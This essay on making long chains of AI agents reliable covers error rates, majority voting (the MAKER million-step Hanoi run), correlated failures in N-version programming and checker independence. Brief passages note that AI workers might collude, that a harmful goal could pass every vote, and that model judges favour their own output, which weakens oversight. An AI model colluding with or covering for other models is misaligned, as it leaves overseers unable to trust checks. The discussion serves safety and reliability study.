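A limit exists because noise destroys information. Sun (2025) explains how to measure the loss in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. If a gate fails with probability ε, its output keeps at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information its inputs carried about an original bit. At ε = 5%, that share is 81%, so at most about 12% is left after a single path of ten gates. A gate with k inputs can combine k paths, and this redundancy can offset the loss only if k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1. Even then, the circuit must be deeper than it would be without noise.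 With three-input gates that fail 5% of the time, a function of many bits needs at least about 24% more layers.

These thresholds are too pessimistic for many systems of AI workers, because ordinary software can count votes almost without error. With a perfect count, voting on a yes-or-no question helps whenever independent voters are right more than half the time. A stricter limit applies again if a model combines the votes, for example when an orchestrator reads three reports and picks the majority answer.

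### Noisy conversations and quantum computers

Leonard Schulman, who worked out the gate thresholds with Evans, had earlier avoided the logarithmic overhead in a different setting. In the 1990s he studied long conversations over a noisy line, where each message depends on the ones before it. If the two sides repeat every message until it is almost certain to arrive correctly, the number of repeats per message grows with the logarithm of the conversation's length. Schulman instead made each transmission depend on everything the sender had said so far, so that later transmissions reveal earlier errors. The two sides then return to the point where they diverged and continue from there.

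With this method, a conversation of any length takes only a constant factor longer than it would on a perfect line. Individual messages don't have to be nearly perfect, because most misunderstandings are detected quickly and waste little time. But the method assumes that errors come only from the line, so it doesn't correct a worker's misjudgment of its task.

Qubits, the basic units of quantum computers, need constant error correction because they commonly fail between once in a thousand and once in a hundred operations. Engineers spread one *logical* qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measure how neighboring qubits relate to each other, which helps locate errors without revealing the stored information. They can't keep three copies and vote because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. According to the threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the 1990s, error correction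 can make the logical error rate as low as desired if the physical error rate is below a certain level.

In 2024 Google demonstrated a quantum memory below this threshold. Each time it enlarged the grid of qubits, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and then to 7 × 7, the logical error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14. Above the threshold, a larger grid would have increased the error rate. The 7 × 7 grid used 101 physical qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. At the same rate of improvement, reaching one error in a million rounds would take a 27 × 27 grid and nearly 1,500 qubits. In a simpler code that protects against only one type of error, the improvement stopped at about one failure an hour, because rare events disturbed many qubits at once.

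### Networks of AI agents

Two 2026 papers apply these ideas to AI agents. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes. It divides a task into true-or-false claims. Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether a group of claims is consistent. Any agent can fail to give a verdict, and any message can get lost.

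In their example, agents check a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 contains an arithmetic mistake. The agents confirm steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on steps 3 and 4. A joint check of steps 1 and 4 passes, which confirms step 4. A joint check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are sound, the mistake must be in step 3. If the agent for step 2 had also given no verdict, the failed check alone would not have located the mistake.

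Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove a formula for the share of claims that stay unresolved in a large network with few short loops. They also prove that missing verdicts, failed checks and lost messages have different effects, so a single noise level cannot represent all three. A company that improves its verifiers may therefore gain little if lost messages are the main problem. Small groups of claims can stay unresolved because every check on them involves too many unknowns, and the paper gives conditions under which extra checks resolve all such groups up to a chosen size.

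All of this assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct, meaning that the false-accept rate is zero. This is partly true by definition in the model, because a claim counts as correct if it meets the system's own standard, even if that standard is an inadequate test suite. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that confident but wrong messages fall outside their theory. Many of the errors Wang and colleagues traced between agents were of this kind, such as reports of lookups that never happened.

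*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) allows for verifiers that accept wrong work. Its central result, used in the earlier table for a chain of 100 steps, is that each independent check multiplies the odds that accepted work is right by the same factor. Aksu derives a threshold theorem from this. If a verifier accepts right work more often than wrong work, enough independent checks can make the error rate as low as desired. If it accepts wrong work more often, reversing its verdicts makes it useful.

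The theorem also covers jobs that split repeatedly into smaller ones. In one example, each job splits into three parts, four times over, giving 121 pieces of work. Workers get the smallest pieces right 55% of the time, and combining three correct parts works 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of success is 15% with one level of splitting and 0.3% with two. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work, seven independent checks on each piece are enough for the whole job to succeed 99% of the time.

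Aksu describes the overhead as small, growing only with powers of logarithms, but this holds only if the verifier never rejects correct work. In the example, correct work passes all seven checks only 21% of the time, so a worker that is correct 55% of the time needs almost nine attempts per piece. The number of attempts also grows as a power of the number of pieces. Accepting work when most checks approve it, rather than all, would avoid this.

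The theorem also requires the seven checks to err independently. Aksu proves that repeated checks of the same evidence can't lead to a better decision than the evidence allows.

Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent failure rate unrealistic. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) replaces it with a weaker assumption, that each gate works with at least a certain probability whatever the other gates have done. If that probability is about 98.4%, alternating between computing and correcting gives reliable results in roughly twice the time. An ambiguous requirement that misleads most of the workers breaks even this weaker assumption, because once one worker has failed, the others are much more likely to have failed too.

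These theorems also apply only when there is a definite right output. In a circuit, every bit has one correct value, so correct copies agree exactly. But two workers may write different database queries that are both right, which would make a majority vote on the text of the queries meaningless. The company would have to compare something with a definite answer, such as the results each query returns for a few test customers. Redundancy also doesn't help if the requirements are wrong, because every worker that correctly follows a mistaken instruction to drop the cents will drop them.

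## Voting on every step in a million-step task

Voting needs a definite right answer, and a move in a puzzle has one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used votes on each move to get a small language model through more than a million moves without a mistake. They built their system, MAKER, at the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant, with a collaborator at UT Austin.

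The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), reasoning models in tests at Apple failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

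### How MAKER chooses a move

Each worker makes one move. It gets the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The worker replies with its move and the new position, and the next step starts from that position.

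Several workers answer the same step. The software discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by listing a disk twice. The remaining replies count as votes, and two votes agree only if they match exactly. Voting continues until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes, the *vote margin* m. With a margin of 3, a step ends after three votes if they all agree. If one of the three differs, the step takes at least five.

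### How the margin controls errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability ε = 1 − p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to build up a lead when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. Since the winner always has exactly m more votes than the loser, the swapped sequence is (ε/p)ᵐ times as likely. The wrong answer therefore wins (ε/p)ᵐ times as often as the right one, and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

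P(all n steps right) = (1 + (ε/p)ᵐ)⁻ⁿ

With m = 1, the first vote decides, and the formula becomes the product rule. Each vote adds p − ε = 2p − 1 on average to the right answer's lead, so building a lead of m takes about m/(2p − 1) votes.

At a 1% error rate, a million-step task has practically no chance of success with a margin of 1 or 2. A margin of 3 gives a 36% chance, and a margin of 4 gives 99% and takes about 4.1 votes per step. Each extra vote of margin makes a wrong decision p/ε times rarer (99 times in this example). A chain 99 times as long needs a margin only one vote larger, so the required margin grows with the logarithm of the chain length n. The table gives the smallest margin for a 95% chance of success.

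| Step error rate | Margin for 1,000 steps | Margin for a million steps | Margin for a billion steps | Votes per step for a million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 30% | 12 | 20 | 28 | 50 |

Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95% chance of completing a million steps. With a margin of 2, an error rate of one in 4,400 is enough. If each of the invoice feature's twenty steps had a 5% error rate, a margin of 2 would raise the success rate from 36% to 95%, using about 2.2 votes per step. This assumes that errors are independent and that the software can match the answers.

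### Why each worker makes only one move

If each worker made g moves, two votes would agree only if all g moves matched. Long sequences rarely match, because most of them contain an error somewhere. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, only a share pᵍ⁻¹ of the votes go to the right sequence or its likeliest rival, so the cost per move rises to about

m / (pᵍ⁻¹(2p − 1))

The cost per move grows exponentially with g, the number of moves in each piece. At a 1% error rate and a fixed margin, pieces of 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much per move as single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much.

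Pieces of ten moves cost only 9% more, though. The formula also leaves out the fixed cost of sending the rules and strategy to every worker, which longer pieces would spread over more moves. So the argument rules out pieces much longer than 1/ε steps, but it doesn't show that single steps are always cheapest.

Splitting the work this finely also requires nearly perfect handoffs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that a million-step chain can tolerate losing something essential in only about one handoff in a million. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chain would succeed less than 0.005% of the time. Voting can't correct these losses because every voter on a step starts from the same damaged input. MAKER avoids them by passing on the exact position of every disk instead of a summary.

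### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on randomly chosen moves. The rates stayed about the same as the team added disks, and small models without reasoning were about as accurate as more advanced ones. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because its service was more reliable. A more expensive model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have had to make the same million moves.

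With a margin of 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of 0.1%, roughly the measured rate for replies of normal length, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of an error-free run with a margin of 3 and a 35% chance with a margin of 2.

Meyerson and colleagues don't report the total cost or the number of calls, but the voting margin required at least 3,145,725 calls. At a 0.1% error rate, about 3,100 steps would have needed extra votes, adding less than 1% to the number of calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens, so the workers probably wrote more than 800 million tokens.

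The result depended on errors rarely falling on the same step. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. This is limited evidence because, at a 0.1% error rate, each run would contain only about ten errors, and seeing no repeats is compatible with up to a quarter of errors repeating.

In the full run, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps if errors had been independent and equally likely on every step. This happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues also counted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same steps. In one, the worker overlooked that the smallest disk lay on top of another, found three legal moves where the strategy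 allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. Some workers read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of them then wrote disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others at the top. Because votes had to match on the new position as well as the move, the workers who made this mistake split their votes between two answers. Both positions had a larger disk on a smaller one, so a simple check for legal positions would have rejected them.

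Steps with an unusually high error rate are the main danger to the method, because the formula assumes the same error rate everywhere. If 40% of the votes on a single step went to the same wrong answer and the rest to the right one, voting with a margin of 3 would select the wrong answer 23% of the time, and the whole chain would fail at least that often. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, in case a particular wording triggers the error.

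### Voting compared with verification

Voting needs no verifier, but it takes more calls per step as the chain gets longer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues proved that this increase is unavoidable for some tasks. In their worst case, the chain follows a path through a tree that forks at every step, and each call picks the right branch with probability p. A wrong turn leads to a part of the tree that looks like any other, so later answers don't reveal the mistake.

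Let γ = 2p − 1 be the gap between the chances of a right and a wrong answer, and let δ be the acceptable chance of failure for the whole chain. If p is at most 0.75, any method that settles each step before moving on, without learning whether it was right, needs on average at least

(n / 4γ²) × ln(n / 8δ)

calls. With a perfect verifier, check-and-retry takes 1/p attempts per step however long the chain is. The table compares the two for p = 0.75 and a 95% chance of success.

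| Steps in the chain | Minimum calls per step without a verifier | Votes per step with MAKER's rule | Attempts per step with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 1 million | 14.7 | 32 | 1.33 |
| 1 billion | 21.6 | 44 | 1.33 |

Each attempt in the last column also requires a check. Voting compares better with checking when workers are more accurate. At a 1% error rate, a million-step task takes 4.1 votes per step, so perfect checks reduce the total work only if each one takes less than about three times as much work as the step. At a 10% error rate, each check can take up to eight times as much.

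If the verifier is imperfect, the logarithmic factor returns because longer chains need more checks per step. The lower bound applies only to a worst case. In software, a wrong step often causes a visible failure later, and the system can go back and correct it.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues also tried voting with GPT-6 Astra, taking 15 votes on every step of their arithmetic chains. It solved all six chains, with no wrong decisions in 96 steps. Unchecked chains succeeded 51% of the time, and at that rate all six would succeed about 2% of the time. The 15 votes cost more than nine times as much per step as their policy of checking every four steps, but that policy relied on a program that could calculate the right answer. The steps were not equally hard, but if they had been, a margin of 2 would have given each chain a 96% chance of success with about 2.2 votes per step.

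### Objections to the puzzle

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps, not because anyone needs the solution. That is reasonable, but the known solution also let them measure the error rate and choose the margin before they started. For most work that nobody can program, they would have to estimate the error rate some other way. Counting how often workers disagree would miss the cases where they all make the same mistake.

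Another objection is that the workers received both the strategy and the division into steps. One commenter in Anon84's Hacker News thread, *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors*, noted that the puzzle is recursive and that the way to break it up is public knowledge. Another guessed that models have also seen how to break up many other problems. Cognizant acknowledges that MAKER only carries out a known plan and names planning as the next thing to work on.

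Meyerson and colleagues made an early attempt at having workers choose the steps themselves, using multiplication. Some workers proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this down to a fixed depth. Using gpt-4.1-mini, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that workers can choose the steps, at least for a kind of problem that people have known how to break up for centuries.

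The restriction to known plans also matters for safety. Meyerson and colleagues make the usual safety case for narrow tasks, and also argue that using several independent workers on each step makes it harder for them to collude. But MAKER can confine its workers very tightly because people had already written the plan. If workers wrote the plan, an error or a harmful goal in it could pass through every later vote.

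### Voting on less regular work

Votes split when a step, such as choosing the data format for the invoice feature, has several right answers. If workers divide evenly between two good formats, a margin of 3 takes nine votes on average instead of three, and if every worker writes something slightly different, no answer reaches that margin. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. That judge can also make mistakes, and it would have to be almost perfect for a chain of a million steps.

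Patel and colleagues apply their voting system to financial documents, customer support requests and contracts. They limit voting to actions that have a single correct output, and they assume that when workers err, they rarely give the same wrong answer. If a model gets an action wrong more than half the time, they recommend dividing the action further or using a stronger model. Their headline error rate appears to be calculated rather than counted from observed errors, so it is little evidence that voting works as well on documents as it does on the disk puzzle.

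*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Agents with similar training can reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, and requiring a larger vote margin then makes that answer more likely to win.

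## Shared mistakes that defeat redundancy

Software engineers argued about shared mistakes in the 1980s, when some proposed *N-version programming* for safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The promised reliability depends on the assumption that teams who work separately will make independent mistakes.

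### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions (such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size), and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program.

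Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a single course could not explain them.

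The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe concerned geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

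### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not really used the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with rules for isolating the teams, controlling their communication and making their programs different. The critics also considered the programs too small and the testing inadequate, and they pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

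Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had isolated their programmers in the same way, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults look unrelated. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for independence and rejected it.

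The UCLA figures give some support to Knight and Leveson. The UCLA team found one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting the programs, and another pair among the 11 it found afterward. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

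Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. They did not say that the method was useless. In their experiment, a vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still called fault correlation a debatable topic in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

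### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would get x wrong. Now pick two programmers at random. On input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

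P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never communicate.

Suppose one order in ten on the invoice feature contains a refund, and 10% of workers write a query that mishandles refunds. Nobody makes any other mistake. Each query is then wrong on 1% of orders on average. If errors were independent, two queries would both be wrong on 0.01% of orders, but the true figure is 0.1%, ten times as high.

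A large enough vote would still remove this error, because 90% of workers handle refunds correctly. As the number of voters grows, the majority goes wrong only on inputs where θ is above one half, and on those inputs adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A high rate of joint failure between pairs is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show how much a large vote can help, which depends on how many inputs most workers get wrong.

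Using deliberately different methods can reduce joint failures further. If one programmer uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative. If method A makes refunds difficult and method B makes discounts difficult, and no order contains both, the two programs never fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that programs built by different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But the methods have to differ in which inputs they make difficult, and a company may not know whether they do until it has seen the failures.

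### The errors that no vote removes

Suppose each worker gets 1% of steps wrong. In a tenth of those errors, every worker gives the same wrong answer, and the rest are independent. The table compares this case with fully independent errors, using a simple majority vote on every step.

| Votes per step | Step error, all independent | Success over 1,000 steps | Step error, a tenth shared | Success over 1,000 steps |
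| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.101% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 0.1% | 37% |

Using more than five votes per step barely reduces the error rate. Shared mistakes leave an error rate of 0.1%, which limits a chain of 1,000 steps to a 37% chance of success, however many workers vote. For a 95% chance, workers could share no more than about one error in 200. MAKER completed a million moves because its workers almost never agreed on a wrong one.

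Real errors don't divide so neatly into shared and separate ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume instead that each model's chance of error on a true-or-false question depends partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on the model's own random variation. If ρ is the correlation that the shared difficulty creates and ε is each model's error rate, the best possible combination of unlimited models still has an error rate of

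Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals the share of questions on which most models are wrong, the same limit that follows from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The remaining error rate depends heavily on the correlation ρ. With ε = 1%, it is about 0.0002% for ρ = 0.25, 0.05% for ρ = 0.5 and 0.5% for ρ = 0.8. A chain of 1,000 steps would succeed more than 99%, 61% and about 1% of the time, respectively. A company would therefore need a good estimate of ρ to predict what voting will achieve.

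### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI agents. They used five agent tools and 23 models, and each model wrote one program in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

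That comparison understates how much the programs had in common. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the other 47 programs, only about 31 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, but at least 419 occurred.

Nearly all of these joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the triangle has an angle wider than 90 degrees. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent tools, although none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Ron and colleagues trace the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A condition about angles was ambiguous, but the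 circle conditions seem to have been hard but not ambiguous.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, about as often as a single program with the circle mistake. Voting removed that mistake only when just one of the three programs had it.

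### Average versions and best versions

A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a less encouraging result. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The vote of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the vote of five achieved 44%. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, which was lower than the 0.98 GPT-OSS reached alone.

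The exact reliability levels are doubtful. Nogueira and colleagues define a program as reliable if it passes every test for its problem, but their counts imply that only about 68% of the programs they kept did so, not 88%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare voting with different baselines. In both, voting beat the average program, which is the gain Ron and colleagues emphasize, but it did not beat the best one. It could not have done so in the replication, where 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

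The right comparison depends on whether the company can identify the best version. In the replication, the 200 acceptance tests would not have been enough to identify it, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing them all. The strongest model is easier to identify, since benchmarks cover many problems. If one model is clearly better than the others, the company should ask whether a vote that includes the weaker models would do better than that model alone.

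Adding weaker models to a vote may not improve on the best model, even if all the models err independently. Suppose a model with a 2% error rate votes with two models that each have a 12% error rate. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.9% of the time, which is hardly better than the strong model alone and takes three times as many calls. Failing to beat the best model is therefore not by itself evidence of shared mistakes. The 43% figure is better evidence because it compares the programs' actual gain with the gain expected if they had failed independently.

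### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Two 2025 papers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike*, found that models agree on wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026) cite both in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*.

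Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. According to Ghanem, *Great Models Think Alike* found that they do and argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models. If so, improving both the workers and the models that check their handoffs could make the checks less independent.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Their score for joint failures is zero when two programs fail the same tests only as often as chance predicts. It averaged 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least similar pair of models, and 2.40 for a pair of weak models. Weak models often made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models wrote none.

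Part of this difference may come from the score itself. If two programs each fail one test out of ten, and it is the same test, their score is 3. If one of them then fails four more tests, the score drops to 1, even though it still fails the only test the better program fails. Pairs of unequal ability can therefore look more independent than they are, and GPT-OSS solved far more problems than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But this pair also got the most out of voting, with 59% of the possible gain from a vote of three, so the difference is probably partly real.

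Both results may also be right, because two programs can fail the same test without giving the same wrong answer. A checker that compares their outputs would detect the difference. The coding study left out the largest models of its time, so its results don't show what happens with the strongest ones.

### When the checker resembles the worker

A checker can share a worker's mistakes just as a second voter can. Ghanem adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this situation. Let b(x) be the chance that the worker makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses such an error. Then

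P(an error escapes) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

If the cases that are hard for the worker are also hard for the checker, their error rates have a positive covariance, and errors escape more often than the product of the two average rates.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the worker's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker shares some of the worker's blind spots.

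Suppose a checker misses 10% of the errors planted to test it but 30% of the worker's own errors. In the earlier chain of 100 steps, with a 5% step error rate and one check per step, the company would estimate a 58% chance of success if it used the miss rate for planted errors. The formula for imperfect verifiers should instead use the false-accept rate for the worker's own errors, which gives the real chance of 19%.

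Two studies provide evidence that models share such blind spots. In one, cited by Ghanem, models used as judges recognized and favored their own writing. The other examined about 331,000 C programs written by nine models and found security vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs. All nine models made broadly the same coding errors. Using a checker from a different company may therefore help less than expected, because both models probably learned from much of the same public code. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and attack the same software all fail together.

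A human checker can lose independence too. Someone who reads the model's verdict before looking at the work is more likely to miss what the model missed.

### Which differences help

Changing the model helps more than changing the instructions. The table shows the share of the possible gain that votes of three achieved in Nogueira and colleagues' study.

| What varied | Same for all three programs | Different |
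| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 41% | 44% |

One prompting strategy, asking for unconventional solutions, made little difference. Programs could also look more varied than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall measurements of a grid, such as its size, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

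Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is the best policy if the models make independent errors. That policy can fail if their errors are correlated. In one example, four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered a medical question correctly by majority vote. A group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong because most of them made the same error.

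Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose varied models without knowing their errors in advance. They collected responses from 38 models to ordinary chat prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together instead of separately. After adjusting for length and for the characters used, they counted models as more diverse when their responses shared less structure. Such models were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five models selected this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This improvement was small, and choosing models whose answers differed in meaning produced an even smaller one.

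Changing what the workers or checkers look at can make them differ more. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes aircraft that measure speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. For the invoice feature, a second worker could calculate the export's total from bank records instead of writing another query on the same database. If the first worker's query dropped the cents, the two totals would then differ.

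Running the program again with a slightly different input takes fewer resources. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment on programs from the Knight–Leveson study. When an input made a program fail, the researchers tried a slightly different one. Depending on the fault, the program failed again anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. This method works when a fault affects only isolated inputs, but not when the programmer has misunderstood a rule.

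Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which is an important protection against such mistakes. Similarly, if workers all receive the same mistaken instruction to drop the cents, preventing them from asking each other questions removes a chance for one of them to challenge it.

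## Tests and proof checkers as checkpoints in software and mathematics

A program can check a model's work without being prone to the same errors. For example, a script can run an invoice export on an order with known totals and compare the results, and this test works the same way whichever model wrote the export. In 2026, teams of AI agents used mechanical checks like this to finish jobs with thousands of dependent steps. But these checks test only what someone has written into them, so they miss many errors.

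### What each kind of check covers

A *test suite* is a set of inputs with expected results. It accepts any program that produces those results, so if every test order has a price in whole dollars, an export that drops the cents will pass. *Property-based testing* checks a general rule, such as "the exported total equals the sum of the invoice lines", on many generated inputs. *Fuzzing* feeds a program random or damaged input and watches for crashes. It needs no expected results, but it accepts any wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash.

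A *type checker* checks, without running the code, that each value is the type the code using it requires, such as a number rather than text. It covers every possible input, but it can miss a wrong value of the right type, such as a price missing its cents. If programmers define separate types for dollars and cents, the type checker will reject code that confuses the two.

A *reference implementation* is an existing program that does the same job as the new one. Developers can run both on any input and compare the results. The comparison misses mistakes that both programs make, and if the company's old export dropped the cents, the new one passes only if it drops them too.

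A *proof checker* examines every logical step in a proof of a formal statement. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean, a widely used proof checker, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. Proof checking is therefore a very demanding kind of type checking. A core program called the kernel makes this check and almost never accepts a faulty proof. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. The statement might leave out a condition, or assume something impossible, which would make it true but empty.

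### A compiler from 2,000 short runs

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project that closely resembles a chain of short-lived workers. Over two weeks in early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work. The agent read the project's notes, claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, merged its changes and stopped.

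The compiler project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, an average of less than three hours and about $10 per session. If each session had carried a 1% risk of an absorbing error, the chance of ending with a working compiler would have been about two in a billion. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

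Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave the agents. He found that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

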